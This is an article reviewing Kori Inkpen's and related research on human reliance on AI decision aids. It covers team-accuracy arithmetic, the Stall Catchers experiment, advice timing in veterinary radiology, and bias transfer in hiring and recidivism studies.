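# Kori Inkpen on appropriate reliance and trust in AI decision aids

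## What Inkpen argues and how reliance is measured

Kori Inkpen is a Canadian computer scientist who works in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Her Microsoft Research staff profile lists her as Partner Research Manager and head of a team called Future Experiences. She was a professor at Simon Fraser University and Dalhousie University before she joined Microsoft in 2008, and for most of her career she studied how people collaborate through shared screens, workspaces and video calls. The earliest paper on combining human and machine judgement in her dblp bibliography is a 2018 study, with Sarah Tan, Julius Adebayo and Ece Kamar, of predictions about which defendants will reoffend. Later papers covered hiring, medical images and citizen science.

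These papers are about decision aids, AI systems that recommend an answer but leave the final decision to a person. For example, a radiologist might see a suggested diagnosis, or a recruiter a suggested candidate. Whether the aid improves the decision depends on what the person does with the suggestion. People sometimes accept wrong advice, which is called overreliance, and sometimes reject correct advice, which is called under-reliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice.

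Inkpen posed the problem as a question in two talks in 2020. The title of one, "Does My AI Help or Hurt?", implies that AI advice can make a decision worse. In the abstract of the other, *When Humans and AI Collide*, Inkpen (2020) asks what happens when a human and an AI disagree: "Who do you trust?" She aims to draw on the strengths of both and reduce the biases of both, which rules out always siding with one.

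Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* that a human-AI team performs best when the person can accept the AI's correct recommendations and override its incorrect ones. They treat trust as a means to that performance. They warn that an AI which makes too many mistakes on cases the person finds easy may lose that person's trust, and the person then loses the benefit of its good advice. More trust is not always better, though, because they also count trust that exceeds the system's abilities as a cause of misuse.

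Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by asking people about it. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Either can occur without the other. For example, one participant in the experiment by Inkpen and colleagues reported following the AI "out of laziness", which is reliance without any particular trust.

Inkpen usually calls the goal complementarity, while "appropriate reliance" is the term in Microsoft's reports on overreliance, which other people wrote. The ideas are close, but appropriate reliance describes how a person handles individual recommendations, whereas complementarity requires the person and the AI together to perform better overall than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out another difference in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*. Reliance, in their narrow sense, is a choice between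 the person's answer and the AI's, while complementarity also covers a team that discusses the problem and reaches a third answer that neither had proposed.

### The four outcomes and team accuracy

For a task with two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour", let p be the AI's accuracy, a the share of its correct recommendations that the person accepts, and b the share of its wrong recommendations that the person accepts. Each case falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the AI is correct and whether the person accepts its recommendation.

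| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice is correct | Right decision: p·a of all cases | Wrong decision, under-reliance: p(1−a) |
| AI advice is wrong | Wrong decision, overreliance: (1−p)b | Right decision: (1−p)(1−b) |

With only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation lands on the right one. Adding the two cells with right decisions gives the accuracy of the team:

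team accuracy = p·a + (1−p)(1−b)

Perfectly appropriate reliance means a = 1 and b = 0, and the formula then gives 100%. Nobody manages that on a hard task, so the practical question is how far short a person can fall and still add something to the AI. The team beats the AI when

p·a + (1−p)(1−b) > p

Subtracting p·a from both sides leaves

(1−p)(1−b) > p(1−a)

On the left is the share of cases in which the person catches an error, and on the right the share in which the person spoils a correct recommendation. Catches must outnumber spoils. Written as a ratio of rejection rates, the condition is

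(1−b) / (1−a) > p / (1−p)

At 75% accuracy the right-hand side is 3, so the person must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate of correct advice. The factor rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and 19 at 95%. As the AI improves, the person has to be better at telling its wrong advice from its correct advice, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by more. With a 95% accurate AI, someone who catches every error still does worse than the AI if they also reject more than about 5% of its correct advice. Someone who rejects a tenth of the recommendations at random lowers the team's accuracy from 95% to 86%.

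Results from Inkpen and colleagues, whose simulated AI was right 75% of the time, show why the split into four matters. Their most skilled participants agreed with the AI in 73% of cases and their least skilled in 74%, so the two groups seemed to rely on it about equally. Yet the skilled group's decisions were 88% accurate and the other group's 67%. The skilled group accepted correct advice in 68% of all cases and rejected wrong advice in 20%, which add up to the 88%.

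Complementarity requires the team to outperform both the AI and the person working alone. The team outperforms the person only if the advice turns more wrong answers into right ones than right answers into wrong ones. The four cells can't be used to check this because they leave out what the person would have answered unaided.

### Objections to the measure

That omission makes reliance hard to measure. When a person agrees with a recommendation, an observer cannot tell whether the advice influenced them. Inkpen and colleagues raise this problem about their own experiment, where the recommendation was on the screen from the start of each case, because participants may often have agreed with an answer they would have given anyway. For example, a person who is right 80% of the time, never looks at the advice, and makes errors unrelated to the AI's will "accept" 80% of the correct recommendations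 and "reject" 80% of the wrong ones. The ratio of rejection rates is then 4, which is above the factor of 3 for a 75% accurate AI even though the person did not rely on the AI.

One remedy is to ask for the person's answer before showing the AI's advice, then let them change it. Inkpen and colleagues regard this as a partial remedy, because people can fixate on a second opinion as well as a first. It also lets analysts record whether the person's first judgement was right, as well as the AI's advice and the final decision. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) use such data from seven studies of clinicians. Classing all three as right or wrong gives eight possible patterns, compared with four when the first judgement is missing.

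This lets Campagner and colleagues define appropriate reliance more strictly. People must accept correct advice more often than not when they start out wrong, and reject wrong advice more often than not when they start out right. They prove that meeting both requirements guarantees complementarity, which they call "synergy", only under further conditions. Suppose an AI alone gets 90 of 100 decisions right and a person alone gets 67. The person starts out wrong and gets correct advice 30 times, accepting it 20 times, and starts out right and gets wrong advice 7 times, rejecting it 5 times. Both requirements are met, but the team gets 85 decisions right, fewer than the AI alone, because the person rejects ten correct recommendations and catches only five of the AI's errors.

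Complementarity also does not require appropriate reliance. In one of the seven data sets, doctors rated the severity of ulcerative colitis from endoscopy videos. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept their answer 345 times and switched 174 times, so they clearly failed the first requirement. The doctors and the AI together still reached 84%, slightly better than the doctors alone at 83% and better than the AI alone at 80%.

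Complementarity appeared in only three of the seven studies. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues attribute the failure to a "dominance trap", in which people come to rely too much on a strong AI and stop correcting it, but their own counts fit under-reliance better. Across those four studies, clinicians who started out wrong and received correct advice kept their wrong answer in 1,339 of 2,016 cases, about two thirds. Clinicians who started out right and received wrong advice followed it in 169 of 1,188 cases, about one in seven. Clinicians often overrode the AI, and in each of the four studies they were wrong more often than right when they did.

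It also raises the question of why a person should accept advice selectively when the AI is much better than they are. A person who always follows the AI has a = b = 1 and scores exactly p. By the definitions above, they overrely on every AI error, yet they do better than a colleague who is selective but falls short of the required ratio. Ferrario and colleagues consider a perfect AI. No team can outperform it, so complementarity is impossible, but a person who defers to it is part of a reliable process. Less extreme cases already occur. Butler, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Microsoft New Future of Work Report 2025*, summarise a trial by Goh and colleagues in which clinicians who could consult a language model diagnosed written cases less well than the model did alone. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, a workflow that set the two opinions side by side and combined them brought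 clinicians up to the model's level, but not past it.

One reply is that the formula ignores how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose accepting a wrong recommendation does k times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, as might be true when an aid wrongly clears a patient of cancer. The required ratio then falls to p/((1−p)k). For a 95% accurate AI and k = 10, it falls from 19 to 1.9, which a moderately alert doctor could meet. If rejecting a correct recommendation does more harm, the required ratio rises. So "always follow the better AI" is sound advice only for particular stakes and particular skills, and someone has to measure both. Ferrario and colleagues also object that the usual definition of complementarity ignores the time and effort needed to gain accuracy.

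Another difficulty is that correctness is known only afterwards, if at all. A doctor who accepts a recommendation from a system that has been right 95% of the time, and who sees no sign of a problem, has made a sensible choice even in the one case in twenty where the recommendation proves wrong. In the table, that choice counts as overreliance. Ferrario and colleagues observe that a measure of complementarity, which needs the true answer, cannot guide a decision as it is being made, and if the true answer were available then, nobody would need the AI. They would keep the measure, but only to provide evidence from past cases that a given way of working with a given AI is reliable, to be considered alongside evidence about validation, training and monitoring. Complementarity is neither necessary for reliability nor sufficient, since two poor judges can do better together than either does alone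 and still do poorly.

Appropriate reliance, too, seems best used as a rate over many cases with known answers. A designer can then tell whether a change to the aid led people to catch more errors or merely to agree more. This conclusion holds only while the AI, the users and the mix of cases stay roughly the same. Judging a single decision by this measure is unfair to the person, who could not see the answer.

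### Beyond two answers

The calculations so far assume that each case has only two possible answers. Inkpen and colleagues point out in their discussion that when there are more, a person can recognise that the AI is wrong and still choose a wrong answer. They expect text generation to be harder still. A user may keep half of a draft and rewrite the rest, so the response no longer fits neatly into acceptance or rejection, and the effort of editing matters as well as accuracy.

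Inkpen's later work has moved towards such systems. In the abstract of her conference talk *Achievement Unlocked*, Inkpen (2024) compares generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, to the printing press, a tool whose full value came from pairing it with human creativity. Like her earlier talks, the abstract discusses combining human and machine abilities, but it does not mention wrong advice or when to reject it. dblp lists a 2025 paper, with Nathalie Riche and others, on turning written prompts into graphical tools. It also lists a 2024 preprint, with Tan and others, on how closely generative models match people in high-stakes decisions, so she has not dropped the older subject altogether.

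No statement on reliance by Inkpen alone has been found from 2025 or 2026. The report by Butler and colleagues, which lists her among more than fifty authors, recommends helping workers calibrate their reliance on AI, for example by exposing the AI's intermediate reasoning. Its individual pages are unsigned, so the recommendation cannot be attributed to her individually.

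## How user skill and the type of AI error change reliance

The formula for team accuracy does not cover who can tell an AI's wrong advice from its correct advice, or whether some errors are easier to catch than others. Inkpen and colleagues studied both questions in an experiment reported in the 2023 journal article *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*. They recruited 58 volunteers from Stall Catchers, an online game in which the public helps Alzheimer's research by watching short videos of blood vessels in mouse brains. Players decide whether the blood in each marked vessel is flowing or has stalled. The task is hard for both people and software, and players differ widely in skill.

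### The experiment

Each volunteer worked through four stages in one sitting. In stage 1 they practiced on 20 videos without an AI and saw the correct answer after each. In stage 2 they judged 40 videos alone and without feedback, which measured their unaided skill. In stage 3 the AI gave advice on each of 40 videos through a small robot icon that pointed to "Flowing" or "Stalled". The volunteers saw the correct answer after each decision, so they could learn how good the AI was. Stage 4 tested the volunteer and the AI as a team on another 40 videos, without feedback. Half of the videos in every stage showed stalls. Half of the volunteers had the stage 2 and stage 4 videos swapped, in case one set was easier.

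The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors exactly. It was right on 30 of the 40 videos in each stage (75%). They randomly assigned each volunteer to one of three tunings of the AI, and the volunteers knew neither the tuning nor the accuracy.

| Tuning | True positive rate | True negative rate | Stalls missed, of 20 | False alarms, of 20 | Volunteers' accuracy, alone to with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
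| Balanced | 75% | 75% | 5 | 5 | 66% to 72% |
| Under-reports stalls | 55% | 95% | 9 | 1 | 66% to 72% |
| Over-reports stalls | 95% | 55% | 1 | 9 | 68% to 77% |

Accuracy rose from 66% to 73% overall. Inkpen and colleagues found no significant difference between the three tunings across all volunteers. No group went through the four stages without an AI, so practice might explain some of the rise, but accuracy had not improved between stages 1 and 2.

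### Skill and the rejection of wrong advice

Inkpen and colleagues then sorted the volunteers into three groups by their accuracy in stage 2. The last two columns below show how much of the AI's correct and wrong advice each group accepted in stage 4.

| Group | Volunteers | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with AI | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers | 16 | 51% | 67% | 77% | 64% |
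| Middle performers | 33 | 68% | 74% | 77% | 40% |
| High performers | 9 | 88% | 88% | 91% | 20% |

Low performers accepted correct advice in 58% of all cases and rejected wrong advice in 9%, for a total of 67%. For high performers, the figures were 68% and 20%. Low and middle performers accepted the same share of correct advice, but low performers accepted more of the wrong advice, nearly two thirds of it.

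Fifteen of the 16 low performers improved, and the other's score did not change. But they would have scored higher, at 75%, by always following the AI's advice. They rejected correct advice in 17% of all cases and wrong advice in only 9%, so using their own judgement lowered their score by eight points. To beat an AI that is 75% accurate, a person must reject wrong advice at more than three times the rate at which they reject correct advice. The ratio was 1.6 for low performers, 2.6 for middle performers and 8.6 for high performers.

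The low performers were unable to accept advice selectively, which is a problem for the idea that people should. If accuracy on each video were all that mattered, "always follow the AI" would have been the better instruction. But a volunteer who follows that instruction contributes nothing, and the project might as well run the AI alone. Stall Catchers also combines several players' judgements of each vessel into one answer, which is at least as accurate as a trained laboratory technician's. If every player followed the same AI, the combined answer would repeat the AI's errors. That is a reason to want independent judgement from middle performers, but there is little reason to want it from people who are right 51% of the time on a question with two answers, since guessing would do about as well.

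High performers clearly outperformed the AI, but on average they did no better with it than without it, so they did not achieve complementarity either. A rough calculation suggests that the AI corrected about as many of their answers as it spoiled. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, their own answers would have matched 88% of its correct advice and 12% of its wrong advice. When they saw the advice, they accepted 91% and 20%. The increase was smaller for correct advice, but correct advice was three times as common. Nobody can check this directly because the volunteers gave no answer before they saw the advice. With only nine people, the experiment could also easily have missed a real gain.

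Sorting people by a single test also distorts their apparent gains. Someone who makes unlucky guesses on 40 videos is placed in a lower group and will probably do better next time, with or without an AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this regression to the mean with 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain more from the AI when the researchers used the same cases to measure both unaided error and improvement. With separate cases, the link was no longer statistically significant.

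Inkpen and colleagues used stage 2 both to sort participants by skill and to measure their gains, so the correlation they report between unaided accuracy and gain (−0.59) is probably inflated. Stage 1 was not used in the sorting, so it can serve as a check. Low performers scored 53% in that stage, middle performers 68% and high performers 83%. Measured from those scores, low performers still gained 14 points, and high performers gained five instead of none. Regression to the mean therefore explains little of the low performers' improvement and may hide a small benefit to the high performers, although 20 practice videos give an imprecise baseline.

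### Why over-reporting stalls helped the middle performers

Middle performers rose from 70% to 80% with the AI that over-reported stalls, and six of the eight finished above the AI's 75%. They went from 66% to 70% with the balanced AI and from 68% to 72% with the one that under-reported stalls. Neither of these last two rises was statistically significant, and only seven of the 25 people in those two groups finished above the AI.

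Inkpen and colleagues attribute the difference to what the volunteers could already do. Unaided, the volunteers as a whole recognised 75% of flowing vessels but only 57% of stalled ones. An AI that over-reports stalls finds nearly all the stalls, which is where people need help, and makes nine of its ten errors on flowing vessels, where people can often see that it is wrong. An AI that under-reports stalls misses stalled vessels, which people often miss too.

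The volunteers' unaided scores predict this pattern quite well. If they had judged the vessels in the AI's errors exactly as they judged vessels alone, they would have caught about 7.5 of every ten errors from the over-reporting AI, 6.6 from the balanced one and 5.8 from the under-reporting one. They actually caught 6.8, 5.6 and 4.8. Seeing the wrong advice reduced their catches by up to one in every ten errors under each tuning, and nearly all the difference between tunings came from skills they already had. With the over-reporting AI, they recognised 81% of flowing vessels, up from 77% before, so its false alarms did not make them worse at this. The share of stalls they found also rose, from 59% to 72%.

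Tuning made no detectable difference to low performers, who were not significantly better at one kind of vessel than the other and so had no strength for the AI to complement. Middle performers' own accounts fit the explanation. Eleven said they followed the AI when unsure. The four of them who had the over-reporting AI all finished above 75%, while four of the five who had the balanced AI got worse. Following an AI when unsure works best if the AI is good at the cases that make the person unsure. The volunteers did not need to know about the tuning to benefit from it, and most thought the AI made both kinds of error equally often.

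The best result is based on eight people, who scored slightly higher without AI help than the other middle performers. The statistical test that favoured their tuning (p = 0.043) compared accuracy averaged over stages 2 and 4, not the size of the gains. The game's wording may also have helped, because it asks players to find stalls. Some volunteers said a "stalled" recommendation made them watch the video again, and none described double-checking a "flowing" one. An AI that labels more videos "stalled" may therefore make people look more carefully, whatever their strengths.

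The three tunings are also equally accurate only if half the vessels are stalled. In the ordinary game, players see four flowing vessels for every stalled one. At that ratio, the over-reporting AI would be 63% accurate and the under-reporting AI 87%. If the volunteers kept their stage 4 scores for each kind of vessel, both teams would be about 79% accurate, and the advantage of over-reporting would disappear. The team with the over-reporting AI would still find more stalls, 72% against 60%, which might matter more to the researchers who need them.

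The radiologists studied by Yu and colleagues did better when the AI underestimated the probability of disease than when it overestimated it by the same amount. Without the AI, their true negative rates ranged from 82% to 99% and their true positive rates from 20% to 93%. Like the Stall Catchers volunteers, they were generally better at recognising the absence of a problem, so by the argument from complementary strengths they should have done better when the AI overestimated. The tasks differ, since the radiologists estimated probabilities for 15 findings, many of them rare, and Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a mechanism from the pattern. Still, a designer cannot assume that more false alarms will suit people who are good at dismissing them. Inkpen and colleagues propose tuning the AI to each user or to groups of similar skill, which would require measuring users' skill first and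 again as they improve.

### Whether more trust helped

After stage 4 the volunteers rated their own performance and the AI's on a five-point scale. Among the 30 respondents whose accuracy had improved, 16 rated the AI above themselves and three rated it below. Among the 11 whose accuracy had fallen, one rated the AI above themselves and five rated it below. Inkpen and colleagues suggest that people who thought more highly of the AI followed it more and so did better.

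More trust may well have helped here, because most volunteers were correct to rate the AI above themselves. The AI was more accurate than the typical low or middle performer, and these two groups made up 49 of the 58 volunteers.

Weaker skill probably explains much of the link. Low performers had the most to gain, none of them got worse, and they had good reason to rate themselves poorly. The average ratings fit this explanation. People who improved rated the AI higher than people who got worse did (3.43 against 3.09), and rated themselves lower by twice that margin (2.87 against 3.55). Inkpen and colleagues do not break the ratings down by skill, so their results cannot separate the effect of trust from the effect of low skill. Participants also gave their ratings after the test, when those who felt that the AI had helped them might have rated it more generously.

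Six middle performers said they had ignored the AI, and four of them got worse. Distrust does not explain the decline, because advice that someone really ignores cannot change their answers. The paper gives scores for two of them, which fell by five points each. That is two videos out of 40 and could easily be chance.

Trust also changed while the AI's accuracy stayed the same. The average rating of the AI rose from 2.45 after stage 3, where the volunteers saw every error, to 3.32 after stage 4, where they saw none. The over-reporting AI's final rating was about the same as those of the other two, so its many false alarms did not reduce the volunteers' trust in it, at least over 80 videos.

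### Evidence from other human-AI teams

Stall Catchers is one task with one simulated AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations (Hedges' g), where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The team beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI at the task, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better.

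The low performers in Stall Catchers fit this pattern because they improved but did not reach the AI's level. The high performers fit less well because they gained nothing measurable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves, and the rates at which the three groups accepted wrong advice support that. Part of the pattern would appear anyway, because a more accurate AI leaves people fewer errors to catch and more correct advice to wrongly reject. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) similarly concludes from theory that as an AI improves, full automation eventually does better than the team, because people use even good advice imperfectly.

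Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were not generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers the newer systems, using AI agents to find papers and extract their results. Its October 2026 run included 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. People again did better with an AI than alone, by 0.53, but the team again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence. The analysis excludes simulated AIs like the one in Stall Catchers, which suggests that the shortfall is not limited to them. In both analyses, the results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular decision aid.

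Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that such averages are too pessimistic because most experiments give people little chance to learn. Only ten of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis described experiments that gave participants the correct answers during the main task. Teams in those experiments scored 0.12 above the better of the person or the AI alone, while teams in the rest scored 0.17 below it. The difference is uncertain, and none of the experiments varied feedback directly. The Stall Catchers volunteers got feedback on 40 videos with the AI before the test, but low performers still accepted most of its wrong advice. This brief feedback was not enough for people who could barely do the task themselves.

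Another option is to stop asking people to judge every recommendation. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment by Hemmer and colleagues in which an AI classified the images on which its estimated reliability was higher than a person's and passed the rest to the person. People alone were 67% accurate and the AI alone 75%, but together they reached 84%. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the work this way in advance, too few to establish an advantage. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work performed better relative to the stronger partner, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways.

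## How the order of advice and biased advice affect decisions

In the Stall Catchers experiment, the advice was on the screen from the start, and all three versions of the AI were right equally often. Other experiments that Inkpen co-authored varied when the advice appeared and which model gave it.

### Advice before or after a first answer

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (*Who Goes First?*, 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red flag beside those that scored at least 60%. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded provisional answers first, then saw the output and could revise their answers.

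| | Advice at once | Advice after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings marked as present | 71% | 65% |
| Correct advice accepted | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 38% | 34% |
| Second opinion wanted on a finding that the radiologist marked but the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Images on which the AI seemed useful | 36% | 17% |

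The rows on correct and wrong advice cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the reference answers are most reliable.

People who see a suggestion early may give it too much weight, an effect called anchoring. The 60% threshold helps isolate this effect because findings that score 59% and 60% are much alike, except that only the latter are flagged. Radiologists who saw the advice at once marked 20% of the findings just below the threshold as present and 48% of those just above it. For those who answered before seeing it, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag itself therefore seems to have influenced their answers. The order made little difference for flagged findings that need immediate care, which radiologists marked as present 67% of the time when they saw the advice at once and 65% when they answered first. For less urgent flagged findings, the figures were 76%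 and 65%.

The group that answered first accepted less of the AI's advice, both wrong and correct. Correct advice was far more common. The AI was right on 94% of all findings, so 1,000 findings would include about 940 correct recommendations and 60 wrong ones. At the rates in the table, showing the advice at once would lead radiologists to accept about 19 more of the correct recommendations and two or three more of the wrong ones. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and a missed illness may do more harm than a false alarm. Still, the lower agreement is not evidence that the radiologists had become better at telling good advice from bad.

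The group that answered before seeing the AI's advice hardly used it. They changed 70 of 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Even if every change had been right, their accuracy would have risen by less than one percentage point. Their final accuracy was 90%, compared with 91% for the other group and 94% for the AI alone. But overall accuracy is a weak measure because only 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who marked nothing would have scored 93%.

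Counting how often people accept advice misses the cases where it leads them to seek a second opinion. When radiologists marked a critical finding that the AI had not flagged, those who saw the AI's advice immediately wanted a colleague's view in 22% of cases, compared with 9% in the other group. Fogliato and colleagues infer that the radiologists who saw the advice immediately took the AI's disagreement more seriously. The estimates are imprecise, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

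Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but those who answered first rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work (2.5 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Reopening a finished diagnosis may have felt like extra work. The gap in perceived usefulness was large but not statistically significant in this small sample.

People who form an initial answer before seeing advice can still be influenced by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's estimate about half the weight in their final estimates. They moved towards it whether doing so improved or worsened their own estimate, and this effect appeared stronger under time pressure. Moving halfway is often sensible for someone who cannot tell which estimate is better, but it does not separate good advice from bad.

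### How a hiring model can pass bias to its user

The timing of a model's advice affects how much people follow it, which in turn affects how much of its bias they adopt. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with online workers. Each worker saw eight short biographies and had to pick the four people in a given occupation, such as surgeon. The other four were in an easily confused occupation, such as physician. Women and men were equally represented in both occupations.

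Some workers chose alone. Others saw recommendations from one of three models: one that picked at random, a "bag-of-words" model that weighs individual words, or a neural network. The screen looked the same in each case. The accuracy figures below are averages over six occupations. The gender gap is the share of suitable women selected minus the share of suitable men selected, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

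| Source of advice | Model alone | Person's accuracy | Wrong advice accepted | Gap, paralegals | Gap, surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58% | – | +9* | −6 |
| Random picks | 50% | 57% | 62% | +7 | −13* |
| Neural network | 85% | 66% | 62% | +3 | −3 |
| Bag-of-words | 83% | 72% | 76% | +15* | −16* |

The bag-of-words model was slightly less accurate than the network, but people did better with it because they followed it more. Based on the averages, they accepted about 81% of its correct recommendations, compared with 71% of the network's. They were no more selective with it, rejecting wrong advice from either model at only about 1.3 times the rate at which they rejected correct advice. To beat the model, they needed a ratio of about five.

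Workers also took on more of the bag-of-words model's bias. On its own, that model favoured women among paralegals by 23 points and men among surgeons by 16. An accurate model can pass on bias because average accuracy can rise while one group gains more than another. Without advice, workers picked out about 58% of the women who were surgeons and 64% of the men. With the bag-of-words model's advice, they picked out about 66% of the women and 82% of the men, so the men's advantage grew from six points to 16.

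The model may not have caused the whole increase for surgeons. People who received random advice also favoured male surgeons, by 13 points, although the random picks had no significant gender gap. The paralegal result is clearer because the model's large gender gap was in the same direction as the workers' own, and the workers' gap widened.

People who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any occupation. Peng and colleagues describe the network as unbiased, but their results show that it had significant gaps for paralegals, physicians and surgeons. They suggest that people may follow a bag-of-words model more readily because its reasoning is easier to understand. This is a guess, because the workers saw recommendations without an explanation of either model. Peng and colleagues also warn against choosing an opaque model as a shortcut to less biased decisions.

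A later résumé-screening experiment by Wilson and colleagues found that bias transferred more strongly from AI advice to people's decisions. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the experiment's 528 participants worked with simulated language models that had racial preferences, and followed even moderately biased recommendations up to 90% of the time. People without AI advice chose candidates from each racial group at equal rates, according to *BiasLab* (2026). A human reviewer is therefore not a dependable safeguard against a biased model.

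### Different judgements that were hard to combine

A person and a model with different biases might correct each other's errors. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, using predictions of whether defendants would reoffend within two years. They compared COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in US courts, with the pooled judgements of 20 online workers per defendant. The workers had not seen the COMPAS score, so the study tested the effect of combining separate judgements, not reliance on advice.

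Across 1,000 defendants, COMPAS and the workers were both right in 49% of cases and both wrong in 19%. COMPAS alone was right in 16%, and the workers alone were right in another 16%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right in 81% of cases, far above the roughly 65% accuracy of either alone.

Tan and colleagues trained models to make that choice in the cases of disagreement. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender, where 0.5 is chance. The best combination scored 0.60. A model that used the workers' score and the defendant's details, but not COMPAS, scored 0.59, a difference well within the margin of error.

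The workers were better at identifying people who reoffended (68% against 62%), while COMPAS was better at identifying those who did not (69% against 64%). In Stall Catchers, a similar difference helped some volunteers because they could often recognise a false alarm. Here, little in a defendant's record indicated which judgement to believe. Both judgements depended heavily on age and the number of previous convictions, so they shared many errors. Both were wrong in 19% of cases, compared with about 12% if their errors had been unrelated.

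Tan and colleagues give other possible reasons for the small gain. Arrest records are an imperfect measure of reoffending, the workers were not experts, and only about 340 defendants fell into the disagreement group. A judge might also know things that are not in the data set, though this knowledge can either improve or worsen predictions.

In other settings, combining separate judgements can work better. In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. With two possible answers, this amounts to a majority vote of three that skips the third vote when the first two match. If each of the three is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the vote is right in 90% of cases and needs the second person in 32%. The procedure outperformed giving people AI advice, even with explanations, except when people's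 accuracy was close to chance. The paper attributes the result to people distinguishing poorly between correct and wrong recommendations and relying on AI too little overall.

Generative models added little independent judgement in a follow-up to the recidivism study. In *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models*, Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), again including Tan and Inkpen, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo make predictions about the same defendants. These models are now well behind the best. Their predictions matched the workers' in 83–87% of cases but COMPAS's in only 60–67%. The models were no more accurate than the workers and predicted reoffending too often. A user might take such a model's agreement as confirmation when the model is mostly repeating a human error.

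The models became more accurate when the researchers gave them the workers' decisions or the COMPAS scores, and COMPAS helped more. This fits the idea that advice helps most when it differs from what the recipient would have concluded anyway. Other changes had less predictable effects. Telling Llama to ignore race and other protected characteristics sharply reduced the number of defendants it predicted would reoffend and usually lowered its accuracy.

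Even a blank placeholder photo changed the predictions of the two models that could process images. Mallari and colleagues attribute this to the presence of a photo, but they told the models to act as a judge only in the photo tests, so the instruction may have caused some of the change. They conclude that the models they tested were unsuitable for predicting reoffending.

### Pauses, explanations and bonuses

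Fogliato and colleagues wanted to keep the engagement that came with immediate advice while reducing anchoring. They proposed asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagreed with a confident AI on a critical finding, or requiring a second radiologist's opinion. Other researchers have since tested different changes to the workflow.

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) asked people to rate their trust in an AI from 0 to 10 after each of 30 problems. For each problem, participants answered, saw the AI's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Some answered science questions, and others were doctors making diagnoses. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

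The researchers then changed what people saw according to their last rating. If the rating was below 5, the AI explained why its answer might be right, and if it was above 8, the AI explained why its answer might be wrong. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the supporting explanations reduced under-reliance at low trust from 65% to 44%, and the counter-explanations reduced overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. Among the low- and high-trust cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, accuracy rose from 58% to 68%.

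A ten-second pause when people's trust was high also reduced their overreliance on the AI for science questions. With both the pause and the explanations, the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates fell, so any increase in one error was smaller than the decrease in the other. A message that the AI was "thinking" did not help people with low trust.

Supporting explanations may have helped partly by giving participants time to think, because they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. The method also needs frequent trust ratings. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's previous interactions with the AI, but their estimates correlated only moderately with the actual ratings.

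Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that overreliance can be rational because checking takes effort. Let P<sub>AI</sub> and P<sub>H</sub> be the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ the reward for a correct answer, β the penalty for a wrong one and λ the cost of working it out. Accepting the advice pays at least as well as solving the problem when

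P<sub>AI</sub> ≥ P<sub>H</sub> − λ/(γ + β)

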